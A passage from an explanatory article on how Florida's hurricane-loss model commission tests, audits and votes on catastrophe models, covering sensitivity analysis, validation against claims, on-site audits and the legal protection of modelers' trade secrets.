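- a factor that converts winds high above the ground to winds at the surface

The analyst chooses the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling. This means dividing the range of each input into 100 equally likely intervals, taking one value from each interval, and shuffling the values into 100 sets, each with one value for every input. The 100 runs then cover the whole range of every input. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six inputs would take a million runs.

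Modelers describe the shape of the windfield in different ways, so the Commission gives that input as a quantile. A quantile of 0.345 stands for the value that 34.5% of the modeler's own distribution falls below.

Every storm starts nine miles offshore and moves due west across the coast near Miami, and the modeler follows it for 12 hours. The modeler places an identical $100,000 house at each of 682 points on land, about three miles apart. Each house is one-story masonry, built in 1995, with a gable roof, no shutters and no deductible. The modeler adds up the losses for each storm and divides them by the total value of the houses, $68.2 million. In a sample line from the form's instructions, a category 5 storm causes $4,767,326 of losses, or 6.99%.

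The modeler hands over its input and output files, and the Professional Team runs its own analysis on them before the site visit. The form grew out of a trial that the Commission funded. Southwest Technology Consultants' *Professional Team Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis* (2001) describes the trial and notes that giving every model the same inputs would also let the Commission compare models. Iman, Johnson and Schroeder (2001) added in their slides for a Commission meeting, *Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis for Modeling Hurricane Effects*, that well-chosen inputs would probably expose faulty program logic.

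### Two measures of what matters

The sensitivity analysis uses standardized regression coefficients. The analyst first fits a linear equation that relates the loss Y to the inputs X₁ to X₆:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₆X₆

The coefficients β are not comparable as they stand, because pressure is in millibars and radius is in miles. The analyst therefore rescales each one by the standard deviations (SD) of the input and the loss:

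bⱼ = βⱼ × SD(Xⱼ) / SD(Y)

The result, bⱼ, is the number of standard deviations by which the loss changes when input j rises by one standard deviation and the other inputs stay the same. A negative value means the loss falls as the input rises.

The uncertainty analysis uses the expected percentage reduction:

EPRⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y) × 100%

Here Var(Y) is the variance of the loss across all runs, and E[Y | Xⱼ] is the average loss for a given value of input j. The EPR is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input.

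The 2001 report illustrates this with the sum of four independent inputs, spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and 0 to 4. Their variances are 1/12, 4/12, 9/12 and 16/12, which add up to 30/12. Learning the exact value of the widest input would remove 16/30 of the variance, or 53.3%, while learning the narrowest would remove only 3.3%. Research money is therefore best spent on the widest input.

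Nobody can calculate E[Y | Xⱼ] exactly for a real model, so the analyst approximates it. The analyst first runs all 100 combinations and calculates the variance of the losses, then repeats the runs with only one input changing and the others fixed at their averages. Dividing the variance of the new losses by the first variance gives the estimate for that input.

In a linear model with independent inputs, the EPR is the square of the standardized coefficient. The two measures can differ widely when the relationship is curved. If losses first rose and then fell as an input increased, the best-fitting straight line could be nearly flat, giving a coefficient close to zero even though the EPR was large.

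The Commission's 2025 report includes demonstration results from the Professional Team, which used a stand-in for a modeler's damage functions. Results from real models may differ a good deal.

| Input | Coefficient, category 1 | EPR, category 1 | Coefficient, category 5 | EPR, category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | −0.39 | 14.2% | −0.13 | 2.8% |
| Radius of maximum wind | 0.44 | 16.9% | 0.94 | 88.7% |
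| Forward speed | 0.07 | 0.6% | −0.04 | 0.0% |
| Windfield shape | 0.60 | 37.6% | 0.11 | 1.7% |
| Conversion to surface wind | 0.36 | 15.0% | 0.34 | 12.8% |
| Far-field pressure | 0.09 | 1.4% | 0.06 | 0.7% |

In a category 5 hurricane, the radius of maximum wind accounts for almost all the uncertainty in the loss. This is presumably because the winds near the center are destructive at any pressure in the range, so the loss depends mostly on how many houses they reach. In a category 1 hurricane, the shape of the windfield contributes most to the uncertainty.

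These rankings depend on which inputs the analysts vary and how far. In the 2001 trial, central pressure had an EPR of 92.5% for category 1 storms, compared with 14.2% in the table. The newer analysis includes two more inputs and extends the radius to 40 miles instead of 21, which probably explains much of the difference. If the Commission's ranges are wrong, a modeler could rank its inputs correctly by those ranges and still be wrong about which ones matter most.

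Form S-6 also leaves out some of the most important assumptions. It fixes the category of each storm, so it cannot show how the results would change if category 5 hurricanes were twice as common as the modeler assumes. It does not vary the damage functions either. Standards S-2 and S-3 require the modeler to discuss other aspects of the model that could affect the results, but there is no common test for them.

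The form also does not vary the track, which can greatly affect losses. Iman, Johnson and Watson (2005), in *Sensitivity Analysis For Computer Model Projections Of Hurricane Losses*, used Hurricane Charley as an example. On August 12, 2004, the day before it struck, real-time loss estimates rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, and briefly reached $50 billion when the storm seemed to be heading for Tampa Bay. The final estimates were about $15 billion. The article calculated standardized coefficients for wind speed using a more sophisticated wind model than the one in the 2001 trial. A companion article, *Uncertainty Analysis For Computer Model Projections Of Hurricane Losses* (2005), applied the expected percentage reduction to both wind speed and loss. Iman, Johnson and Watson hoped that their work would influence later analyses of the modelers' own programs.

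Under the 2025 standards, modelers must submit Form S-6 only if they are new or have changed their windfield in ways that could alter the conclusions. The Professional Team reviews whatever analysis the other modelers have done. The Commission has decided to require the form under the 2027 standards and then at least at every other revision, for example in 2031 and 2035. It also plans a similar form for flood models in 2029.

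### How many years to simulate

If a modeler ran the same simulation twice with different random numbers, the loss costs would differ slightly. Standard S-4 requires this sampling error to be negligible for every county. The Commission defines negligible as a standard error below 2.5% of the loss cost. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one run to another.)

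For a simulation of n independent years, the standard error as a share of the average loss is k / √n, where k is the standard deviation of the yearly loss divided by its average. To get below 2.5%, the modeler needs

n > (k / 0.025)² = 1,600 × k²

If k is 5 in a county, meaning the standard deviation is five times the average yearly loss, the modeler needs more than 40,000 simulated years. If k is 10, the threshold is 160,000 years. In the three-storm example from the first section, the average yearly loss was $2.1 million and the standard deviation is about $15.4 million, so k is about 7.4 and estimating the insurer's loss cost would require about 87,000 simulated years.

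Rarer losses tend to give a higher k. That is probably why the Professional Team checks the accuracy for Nassau County, in the state's northeastern corner, the region with the fewest landfalls on record.

A modeler can simulate fewer years by using importance sampling. For example, it might simulate severe storms ten times as often as they occur and give each one a tenth of the weight. The average stays the same, but the simulation contains many more of the storms that account for most of the losses. S-4 requires the modeler to explain its sampling method and how it achieves the necessary precision.

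A model can meet this threshold even if one of its assumptions is wrong. If Storm C is twice as likely as the modeler assumed, a million simulated years would still give a loss cost of about $7 instead of $12, with a standard error of only about 5 cents.

### Matching the losses insurers actually paid

Standard S-5 requires the model to estimate past hurricane losses without bias. The modeler must compare its estimates with claims from at least three insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, which Florida created for owners who cannot find private coverage. The comparison must include Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, along with Helene and Milton to the extent data are available. Houses are tested separately from commercial residential property, such as apartment buildings.

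For each storm, the modeler compares modeled and actual losses as a share of insured value, broken down by construction type, coverage, county or similar detail, and plots one against the other. The winds used in the damage functions must come from its own model, not directly from a published map of the storm's winds, so the test covers wind and damage together. The modeler may keep the comparison with Citizens' claims secret, but the public submission includes Form S-4, which has five comparisons with insurers' data.

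A model can be unbiased overall and still be quite wrong about individual storms. Suppose three hurricanes cost an insurer $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, and the model estimates $140 million, $150 million and $310 million. Both totals are $600 million, but the model is 40% too high for the first storm and 25% too low for the second. The scatter plots would show these errors, but S-5 sets no limit on how much scatter is acceptable.

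In marketing material for clients, Moody's RMS (2023) said its hurricane model's losses were within 3% of observed losses for a set of events in its Florida submission. If the 3% refers to all the events together, large errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The company also reported checking the model against more than 175 combinations of an insurance portfolio and a storm. These are not all independent tests, because portfolios hit by the same hurricane share any error the model makes in that hurricane's winds.

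Modelers use insurers' claims to build their damage functions, and S-5 does not require them to test the model on storms left out of that work. A good match between modeled and actual losses may therefore partly reflect the calibration. Recent hurricanes are a better test when the modeler finished its damage functions before the claims came in, so the requirement to include the latest storms helps.

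### Comparing the modeled average with history

Under Standard S-6, the modeler compares two figures for the average yearly loss across the state, one from the simulated storms and one from running the storms in the base set through the model. The difference must be reasonable by statistical norms, given the amount of data. The modeler reports both figures on Form S-5, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

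The 95% confidence interval around the historical average loss is likely to be wide. Suppose k, the ratio of the standard deviation of annual losses to their mean, is 3 for the whole state. It would be higher for a single county, because a storm is less common in one place than somewhere in Florida. The average over 125 years then has a standard error of 3 / √125, or about 27%, and the interval extends about 53% either way. One model could put the average loss at half the historical figure and another at one and a half times that figure, a threefold difference, and the comparison would not give statistical grounds for rejecting either model.

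The historical figure is also calculated with damage functions, so it isn't the amount that insurers paid. The modeler normally uses the same functions for both sets of storms and must justify any difference in how it treats the two sets. An error that doubled the damage in every hurricane would therefore double both averages, and they would agree as closely as before. Only the comparison with insurers' claims under S-5 could reveal the error.

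## What does the Professional Team check on site?

The modeler prepares nearly all the evidence the standards require. The Professional Team checks that evidence by watching the model run and reading the underlying code and data, and reports its findings before the Commission votes.

### The calendar for the 2025 standards

The Commission gives modelers a year to adapt to each new edition of the standards. The Commission's 2025 report sets these dates for the current one:

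| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1, 2026 | Deadline for modelers to file a submission and declare the model ready for review |
| January 2027 | The Commission meets to review the submissions |
| January to April 2027 | The Professional Team visits the modelers |
| April to May 2027 | The team carries out additional verification reviews where necessary |
| May to July 2027 | The Commission votes on each model |

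November 1, 2026, is a Sunday, so under the Commission's rules the deadline moves to Monday, November 2. The Commission treats the six modelers that met the 2023 standards as existing modelers. Any other applicant counts as new, even a past participant such as Applied Research Associates. A new modeler must explain every component of its model, while an existing one can focus on what has changed.

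The submission must explain how the model meets each standard, and repeating the standard's wording is not enough. A modeler also cannot answer a disclosure just by promising to show the material to the Professional Team. The Commission writes the disclosures so that modelers can answer them without revealing trade secrets.

The last cycle followed a similar schedule. The Commission reviewed submissions on January 3, 2025, and the team made its visits from February to late May. Insurance Journal reported that the models from Karen Clark & Company and Cotality were the first to gain acceptance.

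### Deficiencies and issues

At its January meeting, the Commission sorts its concerns about each submission into deficiencies and issues. A deficiency is missing documentation, which includes incomplete, unclear or irrelevant answers. The Professional Team and state staff propose a list, and the Commission edits it and sets a deadline for corrections. If the modeler misses the deadline, the review ends, and the modeler cannot apply again until after the Commission's next revision or review of the standards, normally two years later. The chair may allow more time in unusual circumstances.

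The Commission publishes a report on each of the team's audits, and those from 2025 show what counts as a deficiency. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk lists three, all omissions: the analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael under Standard S-5, half of an answer about damage functions, and the total number of those functions. The Commission's report on Moody's (2025) lists two, one of them a failure to respond to any part of Standard M-1. The Commission's report on Impact Forecasting (2025) lists one, for blank cells on Form M-1. Karen Clark & Company had none. The other three companies corrected their deficiencies on time. Most of the deficiencies were clerical, but the missing hurricane analyses matter because Irma and Michael are among the main tests of whether a model matches real losses.

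An issue is a question about how the model operates or whether its theory is sound. The modeler answers it in person, first to the team on site and then to the Commission at the meeting where it decides whether to accept the model. The Commission may not use an issue to demand public documents from one modeler alone, because that company would reveal more than its competitors. If the Commission thinks the public needs the information, it has to add a disclosure that applies to all modelers.

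The Commission's treatment of AI looks like an example of this. In January 2025 it raised the issue of AI, and the team told modelers to discuss it during their audits. In October it adopted the two AI standards, one of which requires every modeler to describe publicly how its software engineers use AI. The rule is fair to competitors, but a doubt about a single model may never be answered publicly.

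### Who the reviewers are

The team covers five disciplines: meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science. In November 2025 it had eleven members, three of them meteorologists and two from each of the other fields. The State Board of Administration, which houses the Commission, recruits the members and signs a contract with each. Its staff consider candidates' credentials, fees, availability and conflicts of interest.

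Usually one person from each discipline reviews a model, and one or two colleagues observe. Mark Johnson, a statistician, led the 2025 audits of both Verisk and Karen Clark & Company, with the same actuary and engineer on both. Team members therefore see how several competitors have solved the same problem. They also help the Commission draft the standards, so they know what each requirement is for. But if they overlook a problem when drafting, they could easily miss it in the audit too.

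Each contract has a confidentiality clause, which the modelers have accepted. It forbids team members to discuss proprietary information with Commission members, so the modeler has to present its trade secrets directly to the Commission in a closed meeting.

The Commission also bars team members from contacting modelers or Commission members directly, and bars modelers from contacting either group. Commission members may speak to modelers only during an on-site visit, which they can attend as observers with the Commission's approval. All other communication goes through state staff. Before a visit, a modeler can ask for one conference call with the team to clarify what to prepare. These rules make it harder for a modeler to lobby its reviewers, or for one Commission member to learn things the others don't know.

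### Questions before the visit

Staff tell the modeler the date of the visit at least two months ahead. The team then sends a pre-visit letter with questions about the submission. Many of the questions to Verisk in 2025 were about maps showing how loss costs had changed in each county since the last accepted version:

| What the team asked | Verisk's explanation |
|---|---|
| What drove the change in Escambia and Santa Rosa counties, in the far northwest? | Hurricane Sally (2020) had raised the storm frequency there in the previous version. Two more seasons without a landfall in the area lowered it again. |
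| Why did Broward County fall while its neighbors rose? | Hurricanes Ian and Nicole (2022) raised the frequency in Miami-Dade and Palm Beach counties. |
| Why did neighboring Pasco and Hillsborough counties differ? | The central point of a ZIP Code had moved from Hillsborough to Pasco. |
| Why did neighboring Gulf and Franklin counties differ? | ZIP Code central points had moved inland in Gulf County and toward the coast in Franklin County. |

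The last two changes were unrelated to hurricanes. When an insurer supplies only totals for a ZIP Code, the model places all the houses at one central point, which moves as the population shifts. Without questions about these changes, a reader could mistake a change in address data for a change in risk.

The answers also show how strongly the models respond to recent storms. Verisk's update, which added two seasons to a 121-year record, raised the statewide loss cost by 8.1%. The company attributed 7.7% to its revised list of historical storms and the simulated storms derived from it. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Karen Clark & Company, the company's storm frequencies rose by 20% to 30% in the part of north Florida where Hurricane Idalia struck in 2023. The team asked both companies what had caused these changes. Whether a model should react this strongly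 to a few storms is harder to judge, and the standards mostly rely on the modeler's justification.

### What happens during the visit

The length of a visit depends on how well the modeler has prepared and how much the team needs to examine. In 2025, Verisk and Karen Clark & Company each had a four-day visit. The Commission's *CoreLogic/Cotality Professional Team Report* (2025) also gives four days for Cotality, while its *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) gives three for the public model, which Florida International University submits. Verisk had 48 participants, including three outside peer reviewers, and the Professional Team had five reviewers. The team therefore had 20 person-days to cover 35 standards.

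After an opening briefing, the modeler presents its model one group of standards at a time, explaining the changes, answering the pre-visit letter and going through every audit item. The person responsible for each component must be available. The modeler must also have its code, data and cited literature ready, along with any insurance claims and engineering tests it has received since the last review.

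The team also supervises live runs of the model. According to the 2025 report, this guards against a modeler recalibrating its model solely to produce desirable results. If a company had used a specially tuned version to fill in the forms, a live run of the real model would give figures that differ from those on the forms.

Modelers have to supply the forms as spreadsheets, with every number at full precision. Rounding could hide a failure of the logic tests described earlier. If a loss cost rose from $7.001 to $7.004 when the deductible increased, the model would fail the test, but both figures would appear as $7.00 on a rounded form.

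For an existing modeler, the team concentrates on changes to the model and on selected unchanged parts. This makes a four-day audit possible, but an old error can go unnoticed through several audits if the team doesn't select the part that contains it.

Before leaving, the team gives the modeler a draft of its report. The modeler may remove trade secrets and point out factual errors. If the team and the modeler disagree about a fact, the report presents it as the team's opinion. The final report must also describe any disagreement within the team about whether the model complies.

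### What "verified" means

For each standard, the team reports whether it has verified compliance and adds notes on what it discussed and reviewed. In a typical note on Verisk's model, the team says it looked at the ten largest movements of ZIP Code central points. The notes usually don't include the figures or show how close a decision was.

The Professional Team checks whether a modeler has used one component to hide an error in another. The reports on Verisk and Karen Clark & Company both conclude, in identical words, that the team found no evidence of a deliberate adjustment. This finding is limited because a modeler could make such an adjustment unintentionally, and a deliberate one might leave no trace.

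The team can verify a standard even when a model differs from the official record. Under Standard M-1, the team compared Verisk's maximum surface winds for historical hurricanes with those of the National Hurricane Center, and Verisk's were generally lower. Verisk explained that it measures a storm's strength by its central pressure and that its wind profile is a different interpretation from the Center's maximum wind. The team verified the standard. The Commission also accepted models that treat climate change differently. Karen Clark & Company raised the intensity of past hurricanes to reflect warming since they struck, while Verisk made no adjustment.

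### When the team finds a fault

If a model appears to break a standard, the team tells the modeler during the visit. The team may respond to a correction that the modeler proposes, but it is not allowed to say how to fix the fault. The 2025 report gives no reason for this rule, but the rule likely keeps reviewers from judging their own solutions and from passing on a competitor's methods as advice.

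Suppose the team found that loss costs in one ZIP Code rose with the deductible. If the modeler suggested a change to the model's code, the team could point out that the same problem would remain in another ZIP Code, but it could not tell the modeler which formula to use.

If the modeler can fix the error during the visit, the team checks the fix and the revised submission before verifying the standard. Otherwise, the modeler has seven days after the visit to request an additional verification review. It must then send its revised documents within 60 days of the request and at least seven days before the review. It must also explain how the error arose, how it was found and how the modeler will prevent similar errors. Some or all of the team then returns to check that the corrections are in the version under review.

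A modeler that disagrees with the team can argue its case before the Commission or withdraw. If it withdraws, it has to wait for the next revision or review of the standards.

Additional reviews are not unusual. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2023) on each company, the team visited Karen Clark & Company under the 2021 standards from January 30 to February 2, 2023, and carried out an additional review on May 2. It visited Verisk on March 20–23 and carried out an additional review on November 2–3. By November the Commission had adopted the 2023 standards.

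Both companies had to correct forms in the 2025 cycle as well. Verisk had used the wrong set of historical storms for four forms, including S-4 and S-5, which compare the model with past losses. It told the team about this and supplied new versions four days before the visit. A manual error had left demand surge out of Karen Clark & Company's calculation of losses from historical storms. The team reviewed the cause and the company's steps to prevent a repeat, and confirmed that the error did not affect the model itself.

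The 2023 standards required modelers to produce most forms by an automated procedure, but not Forms S-4, S-5 or A-2. Verisk's mistake affected all three, and Karen Clark & Company's affected A-2. Both mistakes also affected Form A-3, which the requirement did cover, so automation would not necessarily have prevented them.

### The dispute over Verisk's surface winds

The most serious question in the Verisk audit was about the order of the steps that turn the wind high above the ground into the wind at a house. A model scales the upper wind down to the surface, allows for the storm's forward motion, reduces the result for rough ground, and converts it to the right averaging time. The order makes no difference if every step is a multiplication, but it can matter if one of them is an addition.

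For example, suppose the wind near the surface would be 135 mph, the storm's forward motion adds 10 mph, and trees and buildings then reduce the total by 20%. The wind at the house would be 116 mph. If the model applied the reduction before adding the 10 mph, the result would be 118 mph. These numbers are invented, but differences of a few miles per hour can matter because damage rises steeply with wind speed.

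The team read the source code and found that the order in the code matched Verisk's documentation. This showed that the program did what Verisk intended, but not that the method was right. The reviewers had not reached a consensus when the visit ended on March 27, so the team asked the Commission's chair for one more day. The review continued online on April 3.

Verisk also supplied a test in which the steps were run in a different order, which produced higher winds. Compared with more than 1,900 wind observations from 39 storms, these winds had a larger typical error and a larger bias than those from Verisk's own method. This supports Verisk's method but may not be conclusive. If Verisk had fitted other parts of its wind calculation using the existing order, changing only the order would probably worsen the match even if the new order were physically better.

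Verisk had not changed its windfield since the last accepted version, so the method had presumably been through at least one earlier audit. Verisk's adjustments for friction and gusts assume that wind speed increases with the logarithm of height. During the audit, the team also discussed research that questions whether this holds in hurricanes.

The team marked Standard M-2, on the scientific basis of the model's inputs, as verified. The notes under that standard record that team members had "disparate opinions regarding verification", but don't describe the opposing views. The team asked Verisk to present its calculation to the Commission in the closed part of the June 2025 meeting. The Commission later listed Verisk's model as meeting the 2023 standards, a decision that requires a majority vote in favor on every standard, including M-2.

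## How are trade secrets examined without being published?

The Professional Team relied on an exception to Florida law when it asked Verisk to explain its wind calculation to the Commission in a closed session. The state constitution gives the public a right to inspect records that officials make or receive in their work and to attend meetings where a public body discusses or acts on public business. Under the Sunshine Law, the state's open-meetings statute, a decision is invalid if the body broke the rules when making it, and members can face civil and criminal penalties. Only the Legislature can create an exception, according to the Florida Senate staff analysis *OGSR/Hurricane or Flood Loss Models* (2019). Each house must pass it by a two-thirds vote, and the law must state why the exception is necessary and be no broader than its purpose requires.

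These rules were a problem for the Commission. According to its 2025 report, modelers refused to reveal trade secrets in public meetings because their competitors sat in the audience or could obtain the transcript. They would reveal everything if the information stayed "confidential and within their control". Control is the stricter condition because it means the agency never keeps the document, while a confidentiality law only stops the agency from releasing a document it holds.

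For its first ten years, the Commission had no exception that let it discuss trade secrets in closed meetings. According to the Senate staff analysis, members questioned modelers in open meetings about the parts of a model that were not secret, while the Professional Team examined the secret parts at the modeler's premises and reported its findings in an open hearing. Voting members therefore depended on the team for everything they could not ask about in public.

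The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1939* (2005) made a hurricane model's trade secrets confidential when a private company gave them to the Commission, the Office of Insurance Regulation or the state's insurance consumer advocate. It also closed the parts of Commission meetings and rate proceedings that dealt with those secrets. The Legislature reasoned that publishing the secrets would hurt companies that had invested heavily in their models, and that protecting them would encourage companies to submit their models and show reviewers every aspect of them.

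### Three ways to see a secret

The Commission now examines secrets through the Professional Team's audit, visits by its own members, and closed meetings.

During an audit, the modeler tells the team which material is secret. Reviewers take notes only in workbooks supplied by state staff or on the modeler's own materials. The modeler then reads the workbooks and removes any page it considers secret. Staff seal those pages in an envelope, and the team leader signs across the seal. The envelope stays in a secure place until staff open it at the closed meeting. Before leaving, team members must attest that they have deleted all secret files and notes from their computers and emptied the recycle bin.

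These precautions matter because any document that a modeler gives the Commission is a public record unless the modeler provides it in a closed meeting. A modeler that let a reviewer take a damage table home would risk its publication.

A modeler can strike a passage from the draft of the team's report as a trade secret. If the team disagrees, the passage also goes into a sealed envelope for the closed meeting, and the published report leaves it out.

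A Commission member who observes an audit can send the modeler a prioritized list of audit items to prepare and can question the modeler's staff in separate meetings. Members who attend together may not discuss the model with each other on site. Under the Sunshine Law, a conversation between two members about something the Commission may act on counts as a meeting, which must normally be open to the public.

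### The closed meeting

The Commission holds the closed session on the day it considers a model for acceptance. The modeler first gives a public overview of its model and the changes to it. After the closed session, the public returns to hear how the model meets each standard and to watch the vote. The rules for the closed part are strict:

- Only Commission members, state staff, the Professional Team and the modeler's employees and consultants may attend.
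- The Commission clears the room of everyone else and their belongings. People outside must move far enough away that they cannot overhear the discussion or see the slides.
- Phones, laptops and briefcases must be out of reach, apart from equipment that the modeler or remote participants need.
- The modeler hands out 18 numbered copies of its slides and secret forms. It collects them, along with everyone else's notes, before anyone leaves.
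- During a break, nobody may discuss the session or take notes out of the room.
- State staff record the whole session electronically, but nobody makes a written transcript.
- Members may discuss only trade secrets and any public information essential to understanding them. The modeler must present that public information again in the open session.
- Nobody may vote on the model.

The Commission sets much of the agenda. The modeler must present its audit slides on about 25 items, from the base set of historical storms to the damage functions. Two items come from Standard G-3, which covers AI in the model. G-3 requires no public disclosures, so this session may be where Commission members learn how a modeler uses AI. The modeler must also discuss its trade secret forms, any issues from the January meeting that involve trade secrets, and anything else the Professional Team has recommended.

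The modeler must show the Commission the same material it showed the team. If the material is significantly different, the Commission suspends the review until the team has examined the new version. This prevents a modeler from giving the Commission a more flattering account than the one the team checked. Team members attend to confirm that the material matches, but Commission members must direct their questions about trade secrets to the modeler.

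If a modeler withholds required trade secret information, that is a deficiency, and the Commission will not vote on the affected standards until the modeler corrects it. A modeler can give up the closed session but must then present the same material in public.

Voting members can see far more of a model's technical detail than they could before 2005, but only for a limited time, and they must hand back their notes before they vote. The closed session has no quorum requirement, while the vote requires at least seven of the twelve members. A model could therefore come to a vote after only a few members had heard its trade secrets explained.

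### What the public can read

The Commission posts the final submission for every accepted model on its website, and anyone can request the first version under the public records law. The submission contains the answers to all the disclosures and most of the forms. The Commission has designated only four forms as trade secret items, and a modeler must publish any of the four it does not consider secret. Three of the four have a close public counterpart.

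| Trade secret form | What it contains | Nearest public form |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Comparison of modeled losses with claims paid by Citizens, the state-created insurer | S-4, with comparisons for other insurers' data |
| V-3 | Damage and loss costs for houses with different protective features | V-2, with the percentage change in damage from each feature |
| V-5 | Changes in the V-3 figures since the last accepted model | V-4, with changes in the V-2 figures |
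| A-6 | Loss costs for imaginary buildings, used in the tests of logic | A-1, with loss costs by ZIP Code and no deductible |

An outsider can learn a fair amount from the public forms. Suppose two accepted models give loss costs of $7 and $12 for the same kind of house in one ZIP Code. Form M-1 would show whether the models differ in how often strong hurricanes strike that region, and Form V-1 whether they differ in the damage a given wind does. If neither form explained the gap, the cause might be how each model slows the wind over land, and the outsider would have only the written description to consult. The direct way to find the cause would be to run one model with the other's assumptions, which an outsider cannot do.

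The Commission cannot demand public documents from one modeler alone, because one of its principles is that its review must not restrict competition among modelers or discourage innovation. This limits how quickly the public material can grow, since a new disclosure for all modelers normally has to wait for the next revision of the standards. Until then, a modeler with an unusual method can explain it in closed session if it involves a trade secret.

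Even in closed session, a modeler must withhold from the Commission anything that a contract with a third party forbids it to disclose. The Commission's 2025 report gives no examples, but likely ones are claims that an insurer supplied in confidence and data that the modeler licenses from another company. The general terms of the audit rules contain no such exclusion and require the modeler to show the Professional Team all the secret material behind its submission. The team may therefore be the only outside check on some inputs, much as it was on all secrets before 2005. A modeler could also abuse the exclusion, since it has some say over the contracts it signs.

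### How the exemption became permanent

Under Florida's Open Government Sunset Review Act, a new exemption lapses on October 2 of its fifth year unless the Legislature renews it. Extending an exemption to more records or meetings starts the five-year period again. The Legislature has therefore had to revisit the subject several times.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Protects trade secrets in hurricane models, until October 2, 2010 |
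| 2010 | Adopts a new definition of a trade secret and requires a recording of every closed meeting |
| 2014 | Extends the protection to flood models, until October 2, 2019 |
| 2019 | Removes the expiry date |
| 2026 | Relies on a general exemption for documents and keeps the special one for meetings |

The 2005 definition of a trade secret came from the state's criminal theft law. The one adopted in 2010 comes from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. It requires that the information have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A published formula for how hurricanes weaken over land would fail the first requirement, even if a modeler had built it into private code. A damage table fitted to a company's confidential claims would probably meet both.

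Before the exemption's 2019 renewal, Senate staff had to consider whether the trade secrets were available by other means or protected by another exemption. The Commission answered no to both questions. Staff concluded that the exemption did not appear broader than necessary. The evidence they cited was the Commission's reply, though the Commission has an interest in keeping modelers willing to take part.

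By 2026 another exemption protected trade secrets held by any state or local agency. The Florida Senate's *OGSR/Trade Secret Held by an Agency* (2026) describes a bill that would keep this general exemption from lapsing that October and delete duplicates elsewhere in the statutes. The House passed the bill 106 to 3, according to a final analysis posted by the Senate.

Comparing the Florida Senate's 2025 text of the Commission's statute with the Florida Legislature's act, the Legislature appears to have deleted the clause that made modelers' secrets confidential as records. It also appears to have deleted the words "made confidential and exempt by this paragraph" from the clause that closes meetings about those secrets. The act moves the definition of a protected secret into the clause on meetings, which would otherwise refer to a protection that no longer exists. It keeps the clause that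 exempts recordings of closed meetings. The Florida Senate's summary of the bill confirms that the general exemption still protects the secrets.

The change has little effect on what the public can see. The deleted clause named the Commission, the Office and the consumer advocate as the recipients of modelers' secrets, whereas the general exemption allows an agency to share a trade secret with an official of any other government body whose lawful duties require it. The general exemption also protects agency employees from civil and criminal liability if they release a secret in good faith. Modelers might dislike both of these provisions, but the provisions matter less because the Commission leaves most of the secret documents with the modelers.

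### When the regulator had to see everything

The history of the exemption is linked to the rule, described earlier, that once kept an accepted model out of a rate case unless the Office and the consumer advocate had access to all its assumptions. That condition was not yet law when the Florida Senate considered *CS for CS for SB 1478* (2005), a companion to the House bill on trade secrets. The bill reprints the existing law, which simply made the Commission's findings admissible and relevant. The condition appears in the Florida Senate's 2006 text, so the Legislature must have added it in 2005 or 2006.

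The exemption protected the secrets that a modeler gave the Office and the advocate to meet the condition. If the Office rejected an insurer's rates and the insurer took the case to a hearing or arbitration, the judge or arbitrators could first decide whether the Office and the advocate had received all the assumptions. If they had not, the Commission's findings were inadmissible, even if the model had met every standard.

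The Office and the advocate also had to be free to disclose the assumptions in the rate proceeding, so a modeler that showed them its damage functions under a strict confidentiality agreement would have met only half of the condition. The exemption reduced the risk of disclosure by closing that part of the proceeding to the public. But the statute, unlike the Commission's rules for its own sessions, did not specify who could stay in the room, and a modeler might have worried about the insurer's outside experts being there.

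The insurer was in the weakest position because it needed the model's results as evidence but could not force the modeler to reveal its proprietary assumptions. The word "all" also set no limit on what the Office could ask for. The 51 questions that Rollins complained about in 2008 show how this could work in practice, although his account gives the modelers' side. The Office could reply that it was asking only for what the law entitled it to.

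Since the Legislature dropped the condition in 2008, the Office's actuary and the consumer advocate have seen modelers' secrets mainly as members of the Commission. They cannot repeat in public what they learn there. Florida law allows damages for disclosing a trade secret without consent and makes stealing one a felony in some circumstances. An Office actuary who heard a weak argument for a model's storm rates could vote against the model or propose a new disclosure requirement for all modelers, but could not describe the weakness openly at a later rate hearing.

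### The case against secrecy, and the reply

Most of these arrangements serve reviewers and regulators. Critics of the private models can accept all of them and still object that nobody else can check the results. An insurer must base its rates on an accepted model, so a homeowner cannot avoid paying for what the model predicts and cannot hire an engineer to test it. A university researcher who suspects an error in the code has no right to inspect it.

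The disagreement over Verisk's winds illustrates the objection. The team referred the calculation to a closed session, which has no transcript and whose recording is exempt from the public records law. A reader can see that some of the experts had doubts and that the Commission accepted the model, but not what persuaded its members.

Defenders reply that publication would leave reviewers with less to examine than they have now, because companies would stop submitting their models or stop investing in them. Senate staff argued in 2019 that if a company published all the internal information in its model, others could replicate the model and the company "would lose the entirety of its value". There is some historical support for this, since modelers withheld their secrets when meetings were open, and the Commission's members gained access only after the 2005 exemption.

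The staff's claim about value is probably too strong. Insurers also pay for software, support and regular updates, and a rival could not copy all of these from published equations. But losing even part of a model's value would give modelers a reason to withhold their secrets, so a weaker version of the argument still holds.

Florida law allows more openness for the state's public model, at least for insurers. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, an insurer may use that model "including all assumptions and factors". But the 2005 act also exempted individual insurers' loss reports from public disclosure, including those sent to the state university center under the public model's statute. The Legislature feared that a competitor could use the reports to work out which homes to offer lower prices. An outsider could therefore study the public model's equations but not test them against each insurer's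 claims.

The defenders make a convincing case for protecting equations, code and claims data, but a weaker one for keeping the reviewers' reasoning secret. The Commission could probably publish much of that reasoning without revealing a formula. In the Verisk case, the team could have summarized the objection and explained why some members thought Verisk's comparison with observed winds had answered it. Verisk would still have had the right to strike any trade secrets from the summary.

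## Who votes on a model, and how independent are they?

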